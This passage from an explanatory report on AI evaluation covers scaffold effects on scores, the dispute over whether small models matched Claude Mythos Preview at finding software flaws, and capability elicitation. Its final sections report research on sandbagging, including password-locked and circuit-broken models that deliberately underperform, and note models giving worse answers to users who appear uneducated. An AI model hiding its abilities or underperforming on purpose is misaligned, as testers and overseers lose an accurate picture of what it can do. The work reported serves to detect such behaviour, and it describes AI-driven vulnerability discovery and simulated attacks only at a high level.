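|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
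| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

With the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer successes, which would make the largest gap 10 points, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

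The 40-fold difference overstates the difference in cost. A scaffold resends much of the same text at every step, and providers usually charge less for repeated text. Goose also reports its tokens differently from the other two. When Liu and Han calculated costs at list prices for their own set of scaffolds, the most expensive cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another.

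Scaffolds made little difference on long AI research tasks either. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models in several scaffolds and took the best of three attempts. No model's best score differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Scores averaged over the three attempts varied a bit more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7 Code, so the scaffold mostly affected how consistent the models were.

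### Why the estimates differ

Some of the reported differences are noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 26.7 points. But the test had only 15 tasks, so 26.7 points amounts to four tasks, and rerunning one model with the same scaffold moved its score by 13.3 points.

Liu and Han therefore used reruns as a control. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed a median of 13%.

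If 13% of outcomes change between identical runs, three equally good scaffolds, each tested once on 50 tasks, would show an average gap of about 6 points between the best and the worst. Vats and Golev found gaps of 2 and 8 points, which is about what we would expect if their scaffolds were equally good. The comparison is rough because the 13% rate comes from different tasks.

A small study can also miss a real effect. Liu and Han estimate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time. On their 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. This is better evidence that the effect is small than a non-significant result from 50 tasks.

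Noise can't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result, where the Standard scaffold removed something the model relied on. A model playing an unfamiliar game has nowhere outside the scaffold to store what it has learned. Programming tasks are less sensitive to the scaffold because the files keep a record of the work. Even a minimal coding scaffold supplies most of what the model needs, since a command line lets it search and edit those files and run tests.

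How much the scaffold affects the ranking of models seems to depend on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings were across different scaffolds, where values near 1 mean close agreement. Agreement was 0.85 (interval 0.63 to 0.95) on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, but 0.15 (interval 0.00 to 0.58) on a web-browsing test. The intervals are wide but don't overlap.

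A poor baseline can make any alternative look good. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test software and 73.4% with a complete one. Most of that difference came from how well the researchers had connected the scaffold.

Token budgets also affect the result, because a scaffold that manages memory well helps most when memory is scarce. In another study that Liu and Han cite, better management of the conversation nearly doubled a small model's score when it could read only 20,000 tokens at once. METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens to check whether a tight budget had held it back, and the time horizon barely changed.

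Even among competent coding scaffolds, some work unusually well or badly with particular models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode didn't let the model continue when a reply hit the length limit. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems. A tester who used only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about OpenCode in general.

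For programming, switching between competent scaffolds usually changes the success rate by less than about 5 percentage points. The difference can reach tens of points when a scaffold lacks a tool or form of memory the task requires.

### Why a simple loop can help

It may seem odd that a loop with no intelligence of its own can improve a capable model. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, give a mathematical reason. Imagine a map of one-way streets and a driver who wants to know whether any route leads from A to B. The scaffold asks the model only whether a street runs directly from one junction to another, which the model can look up. The scaffold does the rest:

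1. It starts a list of reachable junctions, with only A on it.
2. It asks the model which streets lead out of each junction on the list.
3. It adds any new junctions to the list and repeats step 2 for those.
4. It stops when it reaches B or finds no new junctions.

With N junctions, this takes at most N² questions, or a million for a map with 1,000 junctions. The scaffold also needs very little memory, because it only tracks which junctions it has reached and which it still has to check.

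A model that must answer the whole question in one pass faces the same limit as in the cup-swapping problem, because its number of layers is fixed but routes can be arbitrarily long. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that simple circuits of fixed depth can solve. Finding a route is one of the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems a computer could solve with very little memory if it always guessed the right next step. Most experts believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can answer the question for every map in one pass.

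The proof also covers models that write a chain of reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input size. A map with 1,000 junctions has about a million possible streets, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the chain would be limited to a small multiple of 20 tokens. Current reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens, so the result explains why loops can help in principle but doesn't show that today's models need one.

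### When training can absorb the benefit

If a scaffold helps a model, a developer could try to train the model to do the same work without it. Gai and colleagues tested this with very small transformers of about 680,000 parameters. One task used strings of correctly nested brackets (Dyck languages), and the other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target.

For each task, one study put a trained model inside a scaffold that searched for a solution, for example by undoing steps that a checker scored badly. The study then trained a student model of the same size to reproduce the recorded searches without the scaffold. The student performed much worse than the original model with its scaffold, and more training data, longer training and different record formats didn't close the gap.

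Three other changes did help:

- A larger student could match the scaffolded model and eventually beat it.
- A student of the same size could match a simpler scaffold, which only deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and tried again. This worked fully only on problems like those in its training data.
- Longer reasoning closed the gap on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. A model trained to write out 19 or 20 steps did as well alone as with the scaffold, while one trained on much shorter reasoning fell far behind.

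The pattern was similar on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with a scaffold that used 85 calls to generate solutions and combine them. A student of the same size levelled off at around 36%, while a student with 4 billion parameters matched the scaffolded score. Part of the larger student's gain may not come from the scaffold, since a model with 4 billion parameters is probably better at mathematics to begin with.

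Some scaffolds also had help that the student lacked. In the arithmetic experiment, a perfect checker identified the valid steps for the scaffold, so its advantage came only partly from the repeated calls. The mathematics scaffold had no checker, so it is better evidence that repeated calls help by themselves.

These results suggest that elaborate coding scaffolds now add so little because the steps they impose are ones developers already train large models to take, such as planning, testing and correcting their work in long chains of reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it on frontier models. Training can't replace a tool that supplies new information, such as a search for yesterday's news.

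Training can make a model more dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when run in another. Sol's difficulties on ARC-AGI-3 may be an example of this dependence, since OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available.

### When a stronger model writes the scaffold

The BigToM result comes from a larger experiment in which Qian and colleagues asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones. They used four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. Each "builder" model received 195 questions with answers, wrote a scaffold and could revise it any number of times. The team then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

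Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% across the four tests and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 62%. All 57 runs of GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold beat its 49%, averaging 76% with a best score of 91%. A scaffold designed by people brought GPT-5.4-mini to 94%.

These scores show that the combined systems work well, but we can learn much less from them about GPT-5.4-mini, because the scaffolds often answered questions with code, without calling the model. The table shows five of the runs for which Qian and colleagues recorded how often this happened.

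| Builder | Questions answered by code or fixed rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (best run) | 86% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (another run) | 62% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39% | 61.4% |

In the run at the top, GPT-5.4-mini answered none of the questions. The 87.9% is the score of a program that Opus 4.7 wrote, so it would have been the same with any other model in GPT-5.4-mini's place. In the best run, GPT-5.4-mini contributed to at most 14% of the answers. The Sonnet run is better evidence about GPT-5.4-mini, because the scaffold used it for more than half of the questions and still scored 87%.

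Some of the improvement came from ability that GPT-5.4-mini already had. When it wrote its own scaffold, its average rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the coding software it used. However, it had 195 worked answers to learn from, which it didn't have when it answered the questions directly.

The stronger target model gained less from scaffolds. With scaffolds from the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 49% to 75% on average, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 76% to 87%. Nearly all of Gemini's gain was on BigToM. In 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, the scaffold lowered Gemini's score, usually on tests where it already did well.

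The programs may also be less general than their scores suggest. On average, code answered about 94% of the questions in BigToM, where the stories follow templates, but only 36% of those in MuMA-ToM, which includes free-form dialogue. A rule that looks for particular phrases could fail on a story a person wrote from scratch, and the experiment didn't test this.

Running the same scaffold with random guesses in place of the model's replies could separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Any drop in the score would show how much the small model had added. A customer who only wants correct answers can ignore the distinction, as long as new questions resemble the old ones. But a claim about what GPT-5.4-mini can do should exclude whatever the scaffold would get right without it.

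The case is different when a model writes its own tools during the test. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold that let it execute code. Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it compared Astra with had no code interpreter. But Astra wrote the programs itself, so they are also evidence of what it can do.

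## Did small models match Claude Mythos at finding software flaws?

The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of whether a model's release tier reflects a real difference in ability. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations. Within two days, a security company reported that small models anyone can download could spot the same flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities.

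### Anthropic's claims

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix important software first. It also said it needed better safeguards before releasing such a model widely.

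Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the search:

1. The model rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
2. Separate copies of the model each took one file, starting with the highest rated. The prompt said little more than to find a security flaw. Each copy could read the code, run the program and test its suspicions.
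3. Another copy checked the resulting reports and filtered out trivial ones.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

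Anthropic also claimed that Mythos was much better at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, had turned known Firefox flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Mythos also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an attack that took full control of a server, with no human help after the initial request. It found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them that way.

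Outsiders couldn't check most of these claims because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic withheld the details. The argument that followed was therefore mostly about a few published examples.

### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

Fort founded the security company AISLE and describes its tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE gave eight models only the function (a short, named block of code) that contained the FreeBSD flaw and some notes about where its input came from, then asked them to look for security problems. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight recognised the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token.

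The OpenBSD flaw is subtler, and results varied much more, even though AISLE's prompts included hints. After a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code, AISLE tested seven of the models on that code.

| Model | Total parameters (active) | Grade on OpenBSD flaw | Runs that judged the corrected FreeBSD code safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion (5.1 billion) | A+ | 3 of 3 |
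| Kimi K2 | Not stated | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not stated | C+ | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion (3.6 billion) | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | Not stated | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | F | 2 of 3 |

Model size predicts very little about performance on these two tests. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, did best on both. DeepSeek R1 did worse on both, although it has more than five times as many parameters in total.

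The last column makes the perfect score on FreeBSD less impressive. In 13 of 19 runs, the models reported the flaw in code that no longer had it. A model that called every function unsafe would also have flagged the original code. The models' explanations of the original flaw were largely correct, so they weren't simply guessing, but for most of them, reporting a flaw was weak evidence that the code had one.

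AISLE also tested models on a short exercise in which code looks unsafe but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly judged the code safe, while many larger commercial models didn't. Fort describes this as close to inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse. GPT-OSS-120b failed even though the smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed, but Opus 4.6 also passed, and one exercise is too little evidence for a general trend.

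Fort concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that a lasting competitive advantage depends more on the software and security expertise around a model than on access to a particular model. AISLE runs such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Fort also says that the tests don't show open models finding and exploiting the FreeBSD flaw by themselves, and accepts that Mythos is almost certainly very capable.

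Others made stronger claims from the same results. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models, and The Decoder's headline was that "the myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models" hunt the same bugs. AISLE had replicated only part of the work. To attack a system through an unknown flaw, someone has to select the code to examine, recognise a flaw in it, confirm that the flaw is real and build an exploit. In its first test, AISLE selected the code for the models and asked them only to recognise the flaw and reason about how an attacker might use it.

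### Selecting the code

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much this selection had helped. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models either the whole file containing each flaw or only the relevant function, with a simple request to find the vulnerability. It ran each model eight times in each condition. The table shows in how many of the eight runs the model named the flawed function as its main finding. Where Semgrep's totals and its list of individual runs differ by one, the table gives both.

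| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 or 4 | 0 | 7 or 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 or 8 |

When given whole files, the models put the right function first in only 3 of 80 runs. Naming the right function is much easier when it is the only one in the prompt, so the function-only columns overstate how well the models understood the flaws. In at least one run, DeepSeek R1 described the OpenBSD problem correctly and then concluded that the code was safe.

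Semgrep concluded that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", which slightly overstates its results. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight whole-file runs, after first naming a different problem, and Qwen did the same for OpenBSD in seven of eight. A later checking stage might have caught these. Eight runs are also too few to rule out a small chance of success per run, and Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD. Semgrep couldn't run Mythos under the same conditions, so its test shows that selection matters but not how much better Mythos would have done.

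A good scaffold can do some of the selection. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided a file into chunks, and then a separate agent examined each chunk, with permission to look at the rest of the project. Vidoc chose the files but not the chunks. It ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 three times on each of five examples from Anthropic's post:

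| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| Botan | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL | Partial | Partial |

Opus 4.6 did not rank the OpenBSD flaw first in any of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs, but it found the flaw in every Vidoc run. Although the two companies graded answers differently, Vidoc's division of the file into chunks probably explains much of the change. "Partial" means the model came close without finding the actual flaw. In wolfSSL, for example, it identified a missing check in the right place but was wrong about what its absence allowed.

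Vidoc's results are good evidence that public models could find some of the flaws in Anthropic's showcase. They aren't evidence about small models, because Vidoc tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were among the strongest public models at the time. Vidoc sells a security product and argues that companies need one to turn model output into reliable results.

AISLE answered the objection about selection with a second experiment, in which small models examined every file in a project. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the simple scanner, which has three steps. The model writes a short briefing on the file in one request and looks for flaws in another, then tries to reject each finding in several rounds of sceptical review. The prompts contain advice about common types of flaw, but the model can't run any code.

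AISLE gave six models the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, about 1,650 lines, and they found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b found it in two of three runs, and GPT-OSS-120b in all three. The OpenBSD flaw wasn't among the scanner's four benchmark targets. AISLE then ran GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model of that generation, on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code. It found new bugs, one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. It also found a possible security flaw, about 26 years old, that FreeBSD's security team was still investigating. AISLE spent less than $100 in total on model use for the experiment's scans and tests.

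A small model may not need to be good at selecting code, since it is cheap enough to run on all of it. Scanning everything works best for flaws that are visible within one file. Fort expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found. Results can also change from run to run. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* repeated the FreeBSD search on about 50 files with two small open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run made that result less certain.

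It is also unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws for the same money. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded rose after Mythos arrived, reaching 262% above the 2025 baseline in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos outperformed earlier AI tools.

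### Confirming that a flaw is real

Scanning every file shifts much of the work to checking the reports. If a scanner raised a false alarm on 1% of 35,000 files, someone would have to check 350 false reports. AISLE's scan of FreeBSD left hundreds of findings even after its automatic review. The team used stronger coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 findings with the highest confidence scores, and reported the ones that held up. Fort doesn't say how many were real, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate. We also don't know whether the original FreeBSD flaw would have ranked high enough for anyone to examine it.

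The review steps did help with the corrected FreeBSD code. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly reported the flaw in all three of AISLE's earlier runs, but did so in none of three runs with the scanner. Across all six models, 17 of 18 runs avoided this error. That count excludes anything else the models wrongly reported in the same file.

Semgrep's April test and Vidoc's replication don't give overall false-positive rates either, which makes a success rate of 3 out of 3 much less informative. Vidoc's workflow divided the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks. If agents had raised false alarms on one in ten of the other 41 chunks, a reviewer would have had about four false reports to sort through for each real one.

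The most reliable way to confirm many flaws is to run the program and trigger them. Software can automatically detect certain memory errors as they happen, and Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 Firefox bugs they had submitted from Opus 4.6 were real. Confirming a flaw therefore depends partly on being able to build a test case, which none of the small models in AISLE's tests had the tools to do. Logic errors, such as a login check that someone can bypass, are harder to confirm because the program doesn't crash or do anything else that software can easily detect.

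Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter, partly because it can check its findings by building exploits. In Anthropic's data, contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the severity Mythos assigned in 89% of them. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that XBOW, a company that tests clients' security with AI, found Mythos less strong at validating exploits than at auditing code, and said it sometimes overstated how much its findings mattered in practice. Security companies got the best results when experienced researchers checked the output.

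### Building a working exploit

AISLE asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and their written answers received grades from A to B. But the models couldn't run anything, and nobody tested their plans. None proposed the method Mythos had used to get around the main practical obstacle, though several suggested alternatives. In a later post, AISLE said it doesn't claim to match Mythos at writing exploits autonomously.

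When Mythos came out, its restricted release corresponded to a large difference in ability at exploit development. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public, was about 3 months ahead of the trend.

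Open models were still well behind the most capable models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested Kimi K3, a leading open model, on the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 made partial progress on many of the flaws but took full control on none of them, while the most capable models took full control on 20 on average. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026), so the much smaller models in AISLE's tests probably couldn't complete any of these exploits either, though direct tests would be better evidence.

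### Completing a whole attack

Taking over a company's network requires more than one exploit. AISI's The Last Ones simulates a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Small differences in reliability at each step compound over a task this long, so two models could perform almost equally on isolated steps but very differently on the whole attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the simulation. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* gives the result for a newer version of Mythos Preview a month later. Each attempt in AISI's April test and in the tests of the open models could use up to 100 million tokens.

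| Model | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | None reported |

About three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The April version of Mythos finished it in three of ten. That difference could easily be chance, so average progress is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind. By July the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

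These results don't show that any of the models could break into a well-defended company. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts inside it. The April version of Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer version completed the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

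AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models lagged further behind on whole attacks than on isolated skills. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks, which put it 4 months behind the frontier. On the simulated networks it performed like Opus 4.5, which put it almost 7 months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 5 months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released 7 months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then.

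AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. Both comparisons were with models that predate Mythos, and AISI warns that they don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos's larger advance.

The reason open models fall further behind on long attacks is less certain. AISI can't tell whether they stall because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they can't stick to a long plan. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours the second explanation, attributing the gap less to basic knowledge than to reliability over long operations.

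### "Mythos-class" as a label

By August, security companies were using "Mythos-class" as a general term for top ability. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested the label on one type of flaw, which lets an application's user reach someone else's data. Reviewers had confirmed 144 examples of this flaw in four projects.

| Model | Share of real flaws found | Share of reports that were correct |
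|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 24.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws and made about five false reports. GLM-5.2, an open model, found slightly more flaws and made slightly fewer false reports. Of OpenAI's three tiers, the cheapest, Luna, found the most flaws, and the flagship, Sol, found the fewest.

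Mythos wasn't tested under the same conditions as the other models. Semgrep could run it only inside Claude Security, which looks for many types of flaw at once. Semgrep also used a different method to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws. The scaffold alone could explain the low score, since the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how well Claude Security finds this type of flaw than of the limits of Mythos.

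## What does a failed test show, and does fine-tuning settle it?

Claude Opus 4.6 never put the OpenBSD flaw first in Semgrep's whole-file test, but it found the flaw every time with Vidoc Security's scaffold. Semgrep's numbers were correct, but someone who saw only those might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't find this flaw unless a person pointed it to the right function.

Going from "the model failed" to "the model can't do it" requires three premises:

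1. The test task resembles the real one and is no harder.
2. The tester tried at least as hard as anyone who will use the model later.
3. Nothing held the model back in the test that would be absent in real use, such as a trained refusal, a habit or deliberate underperformance.

People who test models for dangerous abilities usually need a substitute task, because they can't let a model attack a real company. If the substitute is an easier part of the real task, failing it is strong evidence that the model can't do the real task. A model that can't get through a simulated network with no defenders probably can't get through a defended one. A failure is much weaker evidence if the substitute has obstacles that the real task lacks, such as a strict answer format.

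The premise about effort was false in the OpenBSD case, since Vidoc's scaffold got more out of the model than Semgrep's prompt did. The premise can also be true on the day of the test and false a year later, once users have better methods.

A model's habits can be hard to notice. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who happened to write like one of those users would have underestimated those models.

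### What people could get, and what the model might do

A safety test can aim to establish an upper limit on what people could get out of a model, which Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation. The developer can judge the effort premise by comparing the testers' labour and skill with those of potential attackers. Suppose 100 full-time contractors try to get dangerous help from a model and fail. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try, and each contractor is probably more skilled, so the terrorists would probably fail too.

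That comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repeat the test as scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve, and can restrict the model if the results become worrying. A developer that has published the weights can also repeat the test, but it can't take the model back. The original testers were standing in for everyone who will ever work on the model, including people with methods that didn't exist at the time. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can find a substitute for "the entirety of the ML research community".

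The other aim is to bound what the model might do in deployment that it didn't do in the test, even if no user is trying to bring it out. Redwood Research calls this generalization-bounding elicitation. Hiring more testers doesn't help much if the model behaves differently when tested. Developers have two main methods for this.

One option is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing. This training should remove any reluctance that appears across many tasks. If a model tends to avoid dangerous topics, for example, the developer can include some dangerous tasks in the training, and the avoidance will probably disappear. But a habit that appears only on the tasks in the safety test could survive, because the training never corrects it.

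The other method is to fine-tune the model on the ability in question. This deals with narrow habits more directly, but it needs suitable training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training may not fix the underperformance.

Human demonstrations can also be a poor guide to how a model works best. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts. An agent that learned to copy the humans might do worse than one that used its own approach.

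### Experiments with hidden abilities

It is hard to check whether elicitation has worked on an ordinary model, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a known ability and then trying to recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers across typical examples of a task. It *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. A prompt for translating French words may ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition suits a model that people can only prompt. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and may get dangerous results from abilities that it doesn't possess in this sense.

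The team trained "password-locked" models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good demonstrations, without the password.

| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Recovery from good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Almost complete, from a handful |
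| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Almost complete, from a handful |
| Explaining faults in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Fast at first, but a large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Almost complete, from a few hundred |

On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. The exam questions took more demonstrations, probably because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full worked solution. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, usually even when each area had its own password.

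The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than it did but often stayed far below their hidden level. Testers could likewise underestimate a model that is better at a task than any person who can demonstrate it.

A tester who lacks good demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one that solved very few problems, so there were few correct answers to reward.

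In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a training technique called circuit-breaking, which made the abilities harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses a similar test model, explains that when the password is missing, this training changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers.

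On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. A tester who tried only prompts would have judged that model correctly on multiple-choice questions but badly underestimated its programming ability. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it, and their results suggest that combining methods helps.

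These experiments are most informative when a method fails. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, its failure on an ordinary model is weak evidence of inability. Success in such an experiment is less conclusive, because artificially hidden abilities may be unusually easy to recover:

- A password lock can work as a simple switch, while a natural habit may depend on the context in complicated ways.
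- Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the tasks well before locking them, which may have kept the good behaviour close to the surface.
- The locked models still tried to imitate good answers, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. A natural model might never make a useful attempt.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a similar warning about its own positive results with password-locked models. There is also some direct evidence that the way researchers hide an ability affects how hard it is to unlock. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned the task first and were locked afterwards.

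The experiments are also limited because researchers can only hide an ability they have already seen. They test whether a method restores a known level of performance, so they can't show whether the model could do better. Redwood Research is more optimistic about the differences between artificial and natural cases. It argues that training that penalises underperformance should remove it whatever the cause, and that success on a few very different test models would be fairly strong evidence for this.

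### Revealing an ability or teaching it

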